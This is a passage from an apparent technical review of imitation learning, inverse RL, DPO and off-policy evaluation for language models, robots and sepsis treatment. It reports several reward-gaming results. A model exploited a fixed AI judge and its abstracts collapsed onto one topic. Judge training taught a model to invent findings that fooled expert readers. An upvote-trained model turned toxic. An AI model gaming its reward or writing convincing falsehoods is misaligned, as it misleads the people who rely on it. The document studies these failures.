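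Distribution shift arises because the model trains on other people's text but continues its own text in use. With a robot, finding out which states a clone reaches requires new trials. A language model can generate its own continuations of the recorded prompts, which show the states it reaches and require no new human data. This mainly takes computing time. For the largest model that Wulfmeier and colleagues timed, generating a batch of answers took 1.8 seconds, compared with 1.0 second for a cloning update. However, the generated answers have no scores, so training on them requires some way to judge them.

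Errors still compound when an early mistake affects the rest of an answer. If a model writes that 17 × 24 is 418 instead of 408, it may use 418 in every later step. Foster's guarantee for log-loss rules out error that grows with the answer's length only if the model can represent how the people it copies write, which is doubtful.

A language model cannot undo a mistake by generating more text. Wulfmeier and colleagues illustrated this with a small task in which 10% of moves went wrong. When the learner could return from a wrong state, practising on its own attempts raised the success rate by more than 11% over learning from the demonstrations alone. When it could not return, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An ordinary language model cannot return either, because it cannot delete a token.

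A language model can correct a mistake later in its text. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained models to reason before answering arithmetic puzzles. The models learned to try a combination, reject it when the result was too high and try another. The failed attempt stays in the text but does no harm if the final answer is right.

### Rewards inferred from written answers

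Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn to language models by adding one term to the usual loss. For each recorded token, their method minimises:

−log π(a | s) + λ · (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γ · V(s′))²

The first term is the cloning loss. In the second term, V(s) + log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a), so the expression in brackets is the inferred reward for the token, up to a scale factor. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning. Potential shaping does not affect the cloning loss, but it changes the second term, which links the value of each token to the value of the text that follows. The program can calculate both terms from the fixed dataset.

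On a dataset of 285 million English–German examples, the method raised the BLEU score from 32.34 to 34.63. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, and 34.63 is the test score of the version that did best on separate validation data. The gains on maths problems and summaries were smaller, but the model's answers were also more varied. The method helped most with small datasets and long answers, as expected if it reduces compounding error.

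The team tested whether the inferred reward gave better answers higher scores, but did not use it to train another model. Its rank correlation with standard quality measures was up to 0.65 for summaries, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for maths. For a plain clone, the correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The version tested also trained on some of the model's own answers, which the researchers found important for consistent results.

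*Beyond Imitation: Recovering Dense Rewards from Demonstrations* (2025) shows that fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IQ-Learn when rewards are not discounted. A clone therefore already contains a reward for every token, which the paper uses for further reinforcement learning. The near-zero correlations for Wulfmeier's clones suggest that such a reward may still be a poor guide to the quality of a whole answer.

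### Comparing human answers with the model's own

In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) use the two-level structure of offline maximum-likelihood inverse RL and also require the policy to stay close to a reference model. In practice, training raises the reward of a recorded answer and lowers the reward of an answer the model generated for the same prompt.

One version trains a separate reward model and uses it to train the policy. Another needs less computation because it adjusts the policy directly. On a fine-tuned model with seven billion parameters, this second version raised the average score on six standard tests from 59.48% to 61.03%. An earlier method called SPIN, which generates new answers less often, reached 61.02%. With a model of 1.4 billion parameters, the average rose from 37.27% to 37.69%, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 37.27%. These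 results come from the best of several settings, and language models, not people, wrote the answers in the training data.

SPIN compares recorded answers with the model's own, but it is not obvious why this should help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simple version of SPIN makes the same average update as ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose a model gives answer A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and one parameter controls the choice. Lowering the probability of a generated A moves the parameter by −0.2, and lowering that of a generated B moves it by +0.8. The average change is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, so the generated answers have no net effect. The forms of SPIN that work in practice use a nonlinear loss and answers from earlier versions of the model, so their gains must come from such differences.

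### Judges that learn during training

Two newer methods train a judge alongside the model, much as GAIL trains a discriminator. Cai and colleagues use one language model as both writer and judge. The judge compares a recorded answer with a generated one and predicts which came from the expert, or declares a tie. The writer receives a reward when the judge picks its answer. Bou and colleagues use a separate judge, which takes one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the recorded data. This probability is the writer's reward. In both methods, the writer can reason before it answers, but the judge evaluates only the answers.

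The table compares these methods with fine-tuning on the same answers and, where possible, with reinforcement learning from an automatic checker. All figures are percentages.

| Study and task | Fine-tuning | Learned judge | Automatic checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai: arithmetic puzzles | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Cai: general maths | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Cai: poems preferred to a human's | 5.9 | 25.0 | none exists |
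| Bou: four-digit multiplication | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Bou: arithmetic puzzles in code | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Bou: formulas of molecules | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |
| Bou: grant abstracts that fooled AI judges | 4 | 35 | none exists |

Part of the advantage over fine-tuning comes from letting the model reason. On general maths, Cai and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on answers with explanations written by the original model. It scored 48.6%, compared with 42.3% without explanations. Fine-tuning did best on molecular formulas, perhaps because that task needs less reasoning. Bou and colleagues also trained the models with judges for longer than those with checkers, so their results do not show that a judge is the better source of rewards.

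The judge can also be useful after training. Cai and colleagues generated 16 answers to each maths problem with a three-billion-parameter model, then used the judge to choose among them in a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 49.1% to 57.9%.

The results are harder to interpret for tasks without a checker. The AI model GPT-5 evaluated the poems. For the grant abstracts, people who had or were studying for a biomedical PhD compared a real abstract with a generated one. They mistook the real one for the fake in 55% of cases, up from 44% before the training. But the model received only the title of each grant, so it must have invented the preliminary findings its abstracts described. Training with the judge had taught it to write abstracts that looked real, whether or not their content was true.

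A judge that does not learn is easier to exploit. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write research abstracts that Claude Haiku 4.5, with fixed parameters, would mistake for real biomedical ones. The reward kept rising, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. This collapse did not happen when the judge trained alongside the model, and nearly all the abstracts were then biomedical and covered varied topics.

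An automatic maths checker can grade any final answer correctly, even one that nobody has written before. Fixed human data provides no such checker, so a judge trained on that data has to estimate how good a new answer is from its resemblance to recorded ones. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes rewarding individual tokens of the reasoning to give more detailed guidance, but this requires a record of the experts' reasoning as well as their answers.

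### Offline reinforcement learning on recorded text

If the recorded text has scores, offline RL can use them. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) adapts IQL to language models. The method, ILQL, learns Q(s, a) and V(s) for each token, with a small CQL-style penalty to keep the values of unrecorded tokens low. It also trains a clone on the same text. To generate text, it multiplies the clone's probability for each token by exp(β · (Q − V)) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If the clone gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%, Q − V is −1 for the first and +1 for the second, and β = 1, the second token's probability rises to 83%.

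The team tested this on human dialogues in which one person asks questions about a picture that only the other can see. The reward is −1 for every turn until a program can identify the picture from the conversation. A second version of the reward also subtracts points when a question gets a yes-or-no reply, and a third does so for any short, uninformative reply. The table shows average total rewards in conversations with a simulated partner.

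| Method | Original reward | Penalty for yes or no | Penalty for any uninformative reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| Filtered cloning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| One-step improvement | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |

People had already asked good questions for the original task, so offline RL had little to improve. It helped when the programmer wanted something the people had not been trying to do. Most of the gain over filtered cloning came from one-step improvement, and learning over several steps added less.

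Snell and colleagues also trained models on four million Reddit comments. With a penalty for toxic comments, ILQL and one-step improvement both reached the best possible score of 0, compared with −0.74 for cloning only the non-toxic comments and −3.51 for cloning all of them. A model trained with offline RL to get upvotes, with no reward for politeness, scored 9.83 out of 10 according to a program that predicts upvotes, but its toxicity score fell to −5.00.

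### Direct preference optimisation

Many companies have a different kind of record, in which people compared two answers to the same prompt and chose the one they preferred. The usual model of these choices is the softmax rule for two options. Under this rule, if the answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, people choose the first with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a reward model on these comparisons to predict people's choices. It then samples answers from the language model and trains that model to produce answers with a high reward. A penalty, β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, keeps the language model close to a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model it started from.

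Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. For a prompt x and a complete answer y, the best policy for the second stage is:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β · log(π\*/π_ref) + β · log Z(x). The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO can therefore train the policy π directly, by minimising:

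−log σ(β · log[π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β · log[π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x)])

Here y₁ is the answer people preferred and y₂ is the one they rejected. Training starts with π equal to π_ref and a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to 0.63. The method is offline because it needs no new comparisons or answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced it and reported results similar to or better than those of existing two-stage methods, with almost no tuning.

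The loss depends only on the recorded answers, so it poorly controls the probabilities the policy gives to other answers. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.4 each, and gives a third answer, which is not in the data, 0.2.

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Not in the data | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
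| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

Both policies make the preferred answer three times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss. But policy B usually gives the answer that nobody judged. A penalty calculated on the model's own answers would favour policy A. DPO does not calculate this penalty, even though its derivation starts from it.

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found this problem in a test with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also scored some answers outside the data too highly, but the explicit penalty in PPO, a common algorithm for the second stage, limited the damage. The problem resembles the overvaluing of untried actions in other kinds of offline RL, and the penalty gives protection similar to pessimism. Calculating the penalty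 requires generating text but no new human judgements.

### Why a separate reward model can help

Two-stage methods often do better than DPO even when both use the same comparisons. This is puzzling because neither the reward model nor the answers it scores can add information about people's preferences beyond what the comparisons contain. Swamy and colleagues proved that both methods lead to the same policy if training is perfect and the reward model can represent exactly the rewards that the policies imply.

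They then compared the routes using human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. To make the comparison fair, they trained the policy with DPO in both cases. In the two-stage version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. The reward model had the same design as the policy, apart from its final layer, and trained on the same human comparisons. The two-stage version still did better, by 10 to 12 percentage points in one set of tests judged by GPT-4o. It could also improve a policy that had already been trained with DPO.

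The team considered six explanations and found reasons to doubt that any of the first five was sufficient.

| Proposed explanation | What the team found or argued |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers are more informative | their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons, so they add no information about preferences |
| DPO fails to stay close to the reference model | both versions used the same method of staying close, and the gap remained |
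| Extra generated answers make training easier | nearly tripling the amount of data barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | the two-stage version still helped when all the data came from one model |
| Reward models do better on unfamiliar answers | they did, but they also did better on familiar ones, which needs an explanation of its own |

The sixth explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Similarly, the reward for a maze only has to specify the exit and the walls, while a policy has to give the right direction at every junction. If neural networks can learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will be more accurate than a policy trained on the same data. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best for some simple reward, instead of all policies. DPO doesn't get this benefit, because the reward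 implied by its policy is a Q-function, which is as complicated as the policy. This explanation builds on Ng and Russell's original case for inverse RL over cloning, that a reward can be simpler than the best policy for it.

If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging a summary is as hard as writing one. When the researchers limited summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler, the second stage added only about 1 percentage point. They also tried replacing human preferences with a score that counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with one written by a person. Predicting this score requires knowing the person's summary, and anyone who knows it can copy it. The second stage gave no improvement with this score. In the ordinary task, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one of the same size, which also suggests that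 judging them is relatively simple.

The evidence supports the sixth explanation but doesn't prove it. All these experiments were about summaries, and a two-word limit also leaves any method less room to improve. If the explanation is right, the gap should close once there are enough comparisons to determine the policy directly, but the gap stayed roughly constant up to the full dataset.

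## Judging a policy or a reward before it is used

Nearly all the success rates for robots in this report came from running finished policies, often 50 or more times each. A hospital can't test 20 treatment policies on patients to find the best one, and a robotics laboratory has time for only a limited number of trials. The usual substitute is off-policy evaluation, which uses the recorded runs to estimate how well a different policy would do.

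### Prediction error on held-out runs

The simplest check is to hold back some runs from training and measure how well the policy predicts the people's actions in them. Holding back whole runs is better than holding back single steps, because neighbouring steps are so similar that a policy could do well on a held-out step by memorising the one before it. This check catches major faults, such as images paired with the wrong actions, but it is a poor way to choose between policies that have learned something.

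Success can keep rising while the held-out loss gets worse, as it did in Park and Levine's experiments. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* shows how much success can be lost by using held-out loss to choose a checkpoint trained on human data. The researchers trained cloning with memory on a skilled operator's demonstrations and held back 30% of them. On Square, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss succeeded in 2.7% of trials, while the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7%. On Transport, the figures were 0.7% and 64.0%. The best checkpoint's score is somewhat inflated because it is the highest of about 40 scores from 50 trials each, but luck can't explain gaps this large. Using the last checkpoint was also worse than using the best one.

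Prediction error suits offline RL even less, because offline RL aims to act differently from the people in the data. In the original cart data, everyone who started at dock A turned right at J and failed. For these trips, prediction error ranks a policy that turns right and delivers nothing above one that turns left and delivers every parcel.

### Reweighting the recorded runs

Importance sampling uses the recorded results as well as the actions. It gives a run more weight if the new policy would produce it more often than the people did, and less if the policy would produce it less often. Suppose operators turned left at J in 20 of 100 runs and right in the other 80. They delivered the parcel in 15 of the left-turn runs and none of the right-turn runs. A new policy would turn left 60% of the time, so each left-turn run gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3. The estimated success rate is 15 × 3/100,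 or 45%.

For longer runs, the weight is the product of these ratios over all the steps:

w = π(a₀ | s₀)/b(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁)/b(a₁ | s₁) × …

Here b is the probability with which the people chose each action. If the new policy always takes the same action in a given state, a single disagreement with the recorded actions makes a run's weight zero. A policy that agrees with the people on 80% of steps, independently each time, matches a whole 20-step run with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. Of 10,000 recorded runs, roughly 115 get a weight of 87 and the rest get zero. If the policy agrees on 60% of steps, the expected number of matching runs is below one.

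Chance variation in the number of matches also distorts the estimate. If 80% of the matching runs succeeded, but 130 runs happened to match instead of 115, the estimate would be 90%. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which gives 80%. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that the weighted version tends to be more accurate, although it is biased. An average over 115 runs is still uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way.

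With human data, b is also unknown, so researchers usually estimate it by cloning. If people chose the policy's action with probability 0.80 at every step and the clone's estimate is 0.78, the weight of a matching 20-step run is 66% too large. Weighted importance sampling cancels an error that all the runs share, but not one that differs between runs.

### Estimating values instead

Fitted Q evaluation learns from every recorded step instead of only the matching runs. It trains a Q-network with the Bellman update, but the target uses the action that the new policy would take next, a′ = π(s′), in place of the best action:

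y = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

Fitted Q evaluation estimates a policy's value as its average Q-value in the starting states. It takes no maximum over actions, so it does not itself favour overestimates. But the policy may have come from offline RL, which chose its actions because another network, trained on the same data, gave them high values. Extrapolation error can then distort the evaluation in the same way as the training. If a cart policy goes straight at J, importance sampling gives no estimate because no run in the data matches it. Fitted Q evaluation gives whatever number its network produces for "straight", which could again be 1.3.

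The Robomimic researchers found a case in which Q-values learned from human data were misleading. They gave BCQ the same kind of action model as the clone, with the same settings. The clone acted on a random draw from its model, while BCQ drew many actions and took the one with the highest Q-value. On the skilled operator's data for the Can task, the clone succeeded in 95.3% of trials and BCQ in 32.0%. The researchers attributed the gap to the Q-function. An evaluator that trains a similar network on the same data could make similar mistakes.

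Model-based evaluation runs the policy inside a model learned from the record, as some inverse RL methods do. The model can only estimate where "straight" leads, and small errors can build up over a run.

*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines the two approaches. It starts from a value estimate and uses importance sampling to correct the estimate's errors on the recorded steps. In the example with 100 runs, suppose a Q-network values "left" at 0.9 instead of the recorded average of 0.75. The new policy's estimated success rate is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. The 20 recorded left turns fell short of the network's prediction by 0.15 on average, so the correction is 20 × 3 × (−0.15)/100 = −0.09, which brings the estimate back to 45%. The correction fails when the importance weights fail, so it does not help with "straight".

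### How well the estimators rank policies

Voloshin and colleagues compared 33 estimators on eight simulated tasks and found that none was consistently best. The most successful, which mixes fitted Q evaluation with its doubly robust correction, came within 10% of the best result in only 30% of conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 24%, and it was the best choice when data were limited. Estimators that learn a model of the environment did well on small tasks with plenty of data but poorly on complex ones. On an Atari driving game with runs of 1,000 steps, no value-based or model-based method convincingly beat assuming that the new policy would score the same as the recorded ones.

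In one comparison, a longer horizon made the estimates about ten times less accurate, and a comparable increase in disagreement between the new policy and the recorded behaviour made them about 100 times less accurate. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the policies that differ most from the recorded behaviour.

A practitioner who only has to choose a policy can do so by ranking the candidates correctly, without knowing their exact values. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested how well estimated values rank policies. They ran each candidate at least 1,000 times in simulation to find its true value, then measured the rank correlation between the estimated and true values, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for an unrelated one. The correlation was 0.69 when the data covered the task well and the candidates had been trained on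 those data. It fell to 0.25 on a second collection, which included some human demonstrations and whose candidates often behaved differently from the data. Fitted Q evaluation severely overrated poor policies when it did badly, while a learned model that did badly gave all the policies similar values.

### Choosing settings and checkpoints

Training curves can show that something is wrong with a policy even when they can't show how well it will perform. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives such signs for CQL, which lowers the values of unrecorded actions and raises those of recorded ones. The average Q-value of the recorded steps should rise and then level off. If it rises and later falls, the network is overfitting. The remedy is to regularise the network, for example with dropout, or to use the checkpoint from the peak.

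If the Bellman error stays large and a bigger network reduces it, the original network was too small. In one simulated task, the error was between 1 and 2 per step and the horizon was 30 steps, so the Q-values could have been wrong by 30 to 60. The returns of any two policies could differ by at most 30, so those Q-values were useless for comparing policies.

The researchers applied these rules to real robots. On two tasks with 100 recorded runs each, the curves suggested that the network was too small, and a larger one raised success from 0 of 12 trials to 9 of 12 on one task and 8 of 12 on the other. On a third task, a script generated the recorded runs and the curves showed overfitting. The checkpoint just after the peak succeeded in 7 of 9 trials, and three later ones succeeded in 4, 4 and 2. The difference between 7 and 4 could easily be due to chance. The rules also compare only versions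 of the same method, so they can't be used to predict whether CQL will outperform behavioral cloning.

A fair comparison of methods depends on how many policies the user can try for real. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, call this number the online evaluation budget. Suppose three settings of an offline RL method succeed 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, while cloning succeeds 60% of the time with any setting. A user who can try only one policy does better with cloning, because a random offline RL setting averages 50%. If the user can try two settings and keep the better one, the expected success rate of offline RL rises to 70%.

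Kurenkov and Kolesnikov calculated the expected best score in this way for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using another team's results.

| Policies tried | Cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,794 | 1,773 |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1,954 |
| 3 | 2,179 | 2,072 |
| 4 | – | 2,161 |
| 8 | – | 2,391 |
| 30 | – | 2,832 |

Comparing only each method's best setting would put CQL far ahead of cloning, 2,832 to 2,179. But only three settings were tried for cloning, which exaggerates CQL's lead. When Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave all methods the same number of settings, on tasks from finance, energy management and industrial control, cloning was still competitive when the budget for online evaluation was small. The demonstrators were trained programs, so the budget at which the ranking changes may differ for human data.

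Researchers have also tested ways of deciding which policies to try first. When only a few policies could be tried, choosing at random was often about as good as using fitted Q evaluation or other offline checks. Choosing the policies closest to the recorded actions worked reasonably well on several tasks, though it favours safe policies over large improvements.

Published rankings of methods are an unreliable basis for judging a policy. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares carefully tuned methods on 114 datasets and finds that different choices of benchmark tasks can produce conflicting rankings.

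### What a few real trials can show

In Cowling's ball-picking study, the best result was 37 successes in 40 trials, or 92.5%. A 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 80% to 97%. A policy with a true success rate of 80% would get at least 37 successes in about 3% of such tests.

The uncertainty grows when a practitioner tests many policies and keeps the best. If 20 policies all have a true success rate of 80%, there is a 44% chance that at least one succeeds in 37 or more of 40 trials. The practitioner should therefore test the winner again and report only the new trials. Reliably telling a policy with a 90% success rate from one with an 80% rate takes about 200 trials of each.

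A policy with a perfect test score may still fail occasionally. Forty successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, which may be acceptable for sorting laundry but not for driving.

### Comparing inferred rewards

A useful distance between rewards must be zero when they differ only by potential shaping. On the original roads, for example, it should be zero between the shaped cart reward, which gave 3 for "left" and 2 for "right", and the true reward, which gave 1 and 0.

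STARC, a family of distances that Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this by converting each reward to a standard form that shaping cannot change, scaling the result to length 1, and measuring the distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate used a distance of this type in their work on wrong discount factors. The standard form can be the advantage of each action, calculated for a fixed reference policy. The table uses a policy that turns left or right at J with equal probability, and a discount factor of 0.9. "Forward" always has an advantage of 0 because it is the only action at a dock.

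| | True reward: left, right | Shaped reward: left, right | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original roads | 0.50, −0.50 | 0.50, −0.50 | 0 |
| Right-hand road leads back to J | 0.09, −0.09 | −1.55, 1.55 | 1 |

The two rewards are equivalent on the original roads, but they rank all policies in opposite orders once the right-hand road leads back to J. An analyst should therefore calculate the distance using the transitions of the environment where the reward will be used.

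EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares two rewards and can be used when the transition probabilities are unknown. It removes shaping by averaging over states and actions that the analyst chooses, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect positive correlation and 1 for perfect negative correlation. However, the result can depend on transitions that could never happen.

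Either distance measures accuracy only if the true reward is known, as it is in a simulation but not for people. With human data, an analyst could infer one reward from each half of the record and compare the two. A large distance would show that the record doesn't determine the reward. A small distance would be weaker evidence that the inferred rewards are right, because the same wrong choice model could distort both.

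A more direct test is to train a new policy on the inferred reward in a changed environment and see whether it does what the user wants. Fu, Luo and Levine did this with a maze whose wall they moved and a robot whose legs they disabled. The tester should also train a policy on the true reward, if there is one, because a failure could come from the training instead of the inferred reward.

When no simulator is available, the recorded data may contain a natural test. An analyst could infer a reward from trips made before a road layout changed and use it to predict the trips made afterwards. To detect a shaped reward, the change must make some action lead somewhere new, and simply closing a road does not do this.

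### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues used hospital records to train a program, the AI Clinician, to recommend doses every four hours. It sorted patients into 750 states by their measurements and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward depended on whether the patient survived.

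Weighted importance sampling gave the program's policy a higher value than the doctors' decisions. Death rates were also lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses it recommended, but those patients may have been easier to treat.

The problem with the importance sampling estimate is that few recorded runs match the policy. A patient followed for three days has 18 four-hour steps. If the doctors had a 60% chance of agreeing with the policy at each step, independently of the other steps, they would agree with it at all 18 for about one patient in 10,000. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) cites clinical data in which some treatments were up to 6,400 times as common as others, and notes that this makes importance sampling unreliable even before accounting for hidden causes.

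The holiday season missing from the airline sales records was a hidden cause, or confounder. In intensive care, a doctor may see that a patient is getting worse before the measurements show it, and choose a different treatment. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have identical records, but half are more severely ill, and only the doctors can tell which. A drug raises every patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill.

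| | Moderately ill | Severely ill | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived with the drug | 90 of 100 (90%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| Survived without it | 320 of 400 (80%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

An analyst with only the last column would conclude that the drug lowers survival. Importance sampling, fitted Q evaluation and a learned model would all estimate survival at 72% if nobody received the drug and 58% if everyone did. The true figures are 60% and 70%. Voloshin and colleagues listed this problem as unsolved for records of human decisions, and their benchmark does not test for it.

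A reward for survival partly measures how ill patients were when they arrived, so a policy can look good because the treatment it recommends usually went to healthier patients. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* studies this problem in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients. Its test predicts each patient's outcome from their prognosis, subtracts the prediction from the reward, and checks whether the policy still looks better. The paper presents this as a stress test rather than an estimate of the treatment's benefit, and the subtraction can remove only recorded differences between patients. Rewarding better blood pressure during treatment would give faster feedback, but a policy could then learn to improve blood pressure without improving survival.

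Later re-analysis has weakened the case for the estimated gains. In 2024 Zhiyao Luo and colleagues ran thousands of evaluations on public sepsis data and found that the results depended heavily on the evaluation measure and the reward. In some evaluations, a random policy scored higher than the learned ones.

Newer studies still rely on indirect measures. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) can't test its policy on live patients, so it reports how often the policy agrees with the doctors, along with estimates of its quality and safety. Agreement may reassure a hospital that a policy isn't reckless, but it can't show that the policy is better than the doctors' decisions. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that a policy can score well on prediction error and fitted Q evaluation by copying habits that did not help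 patients. It describes clinical use as still far off.

An analyst can at least report the range of outcomes consistent with the data. Suppose a policy recommends a familiar dose for 70% of patients, and 80% of those patients would survive. For the other 30%, it recommends a dose that nobody has received. Even without hidden causes, overall survival could be anywhere from 56% to 86%. If the doctors achieve 75%, the analyst can't tell from the record whether the policy would do better or worse. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) uses intervals for actions like this that the data don't cover.

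*Medical world models* (2026) calls for prospective validation, meaning tests on new patients. A hospital could first log a policy's recommendations without showing them to doctors, which would reveal implausible doses but not whether the plausible ones help. To find out whether they help, the hospital would have to randomly assign patients to the policy or to usual care, so that how ill a patient looks doesn't affect which of the two they get.
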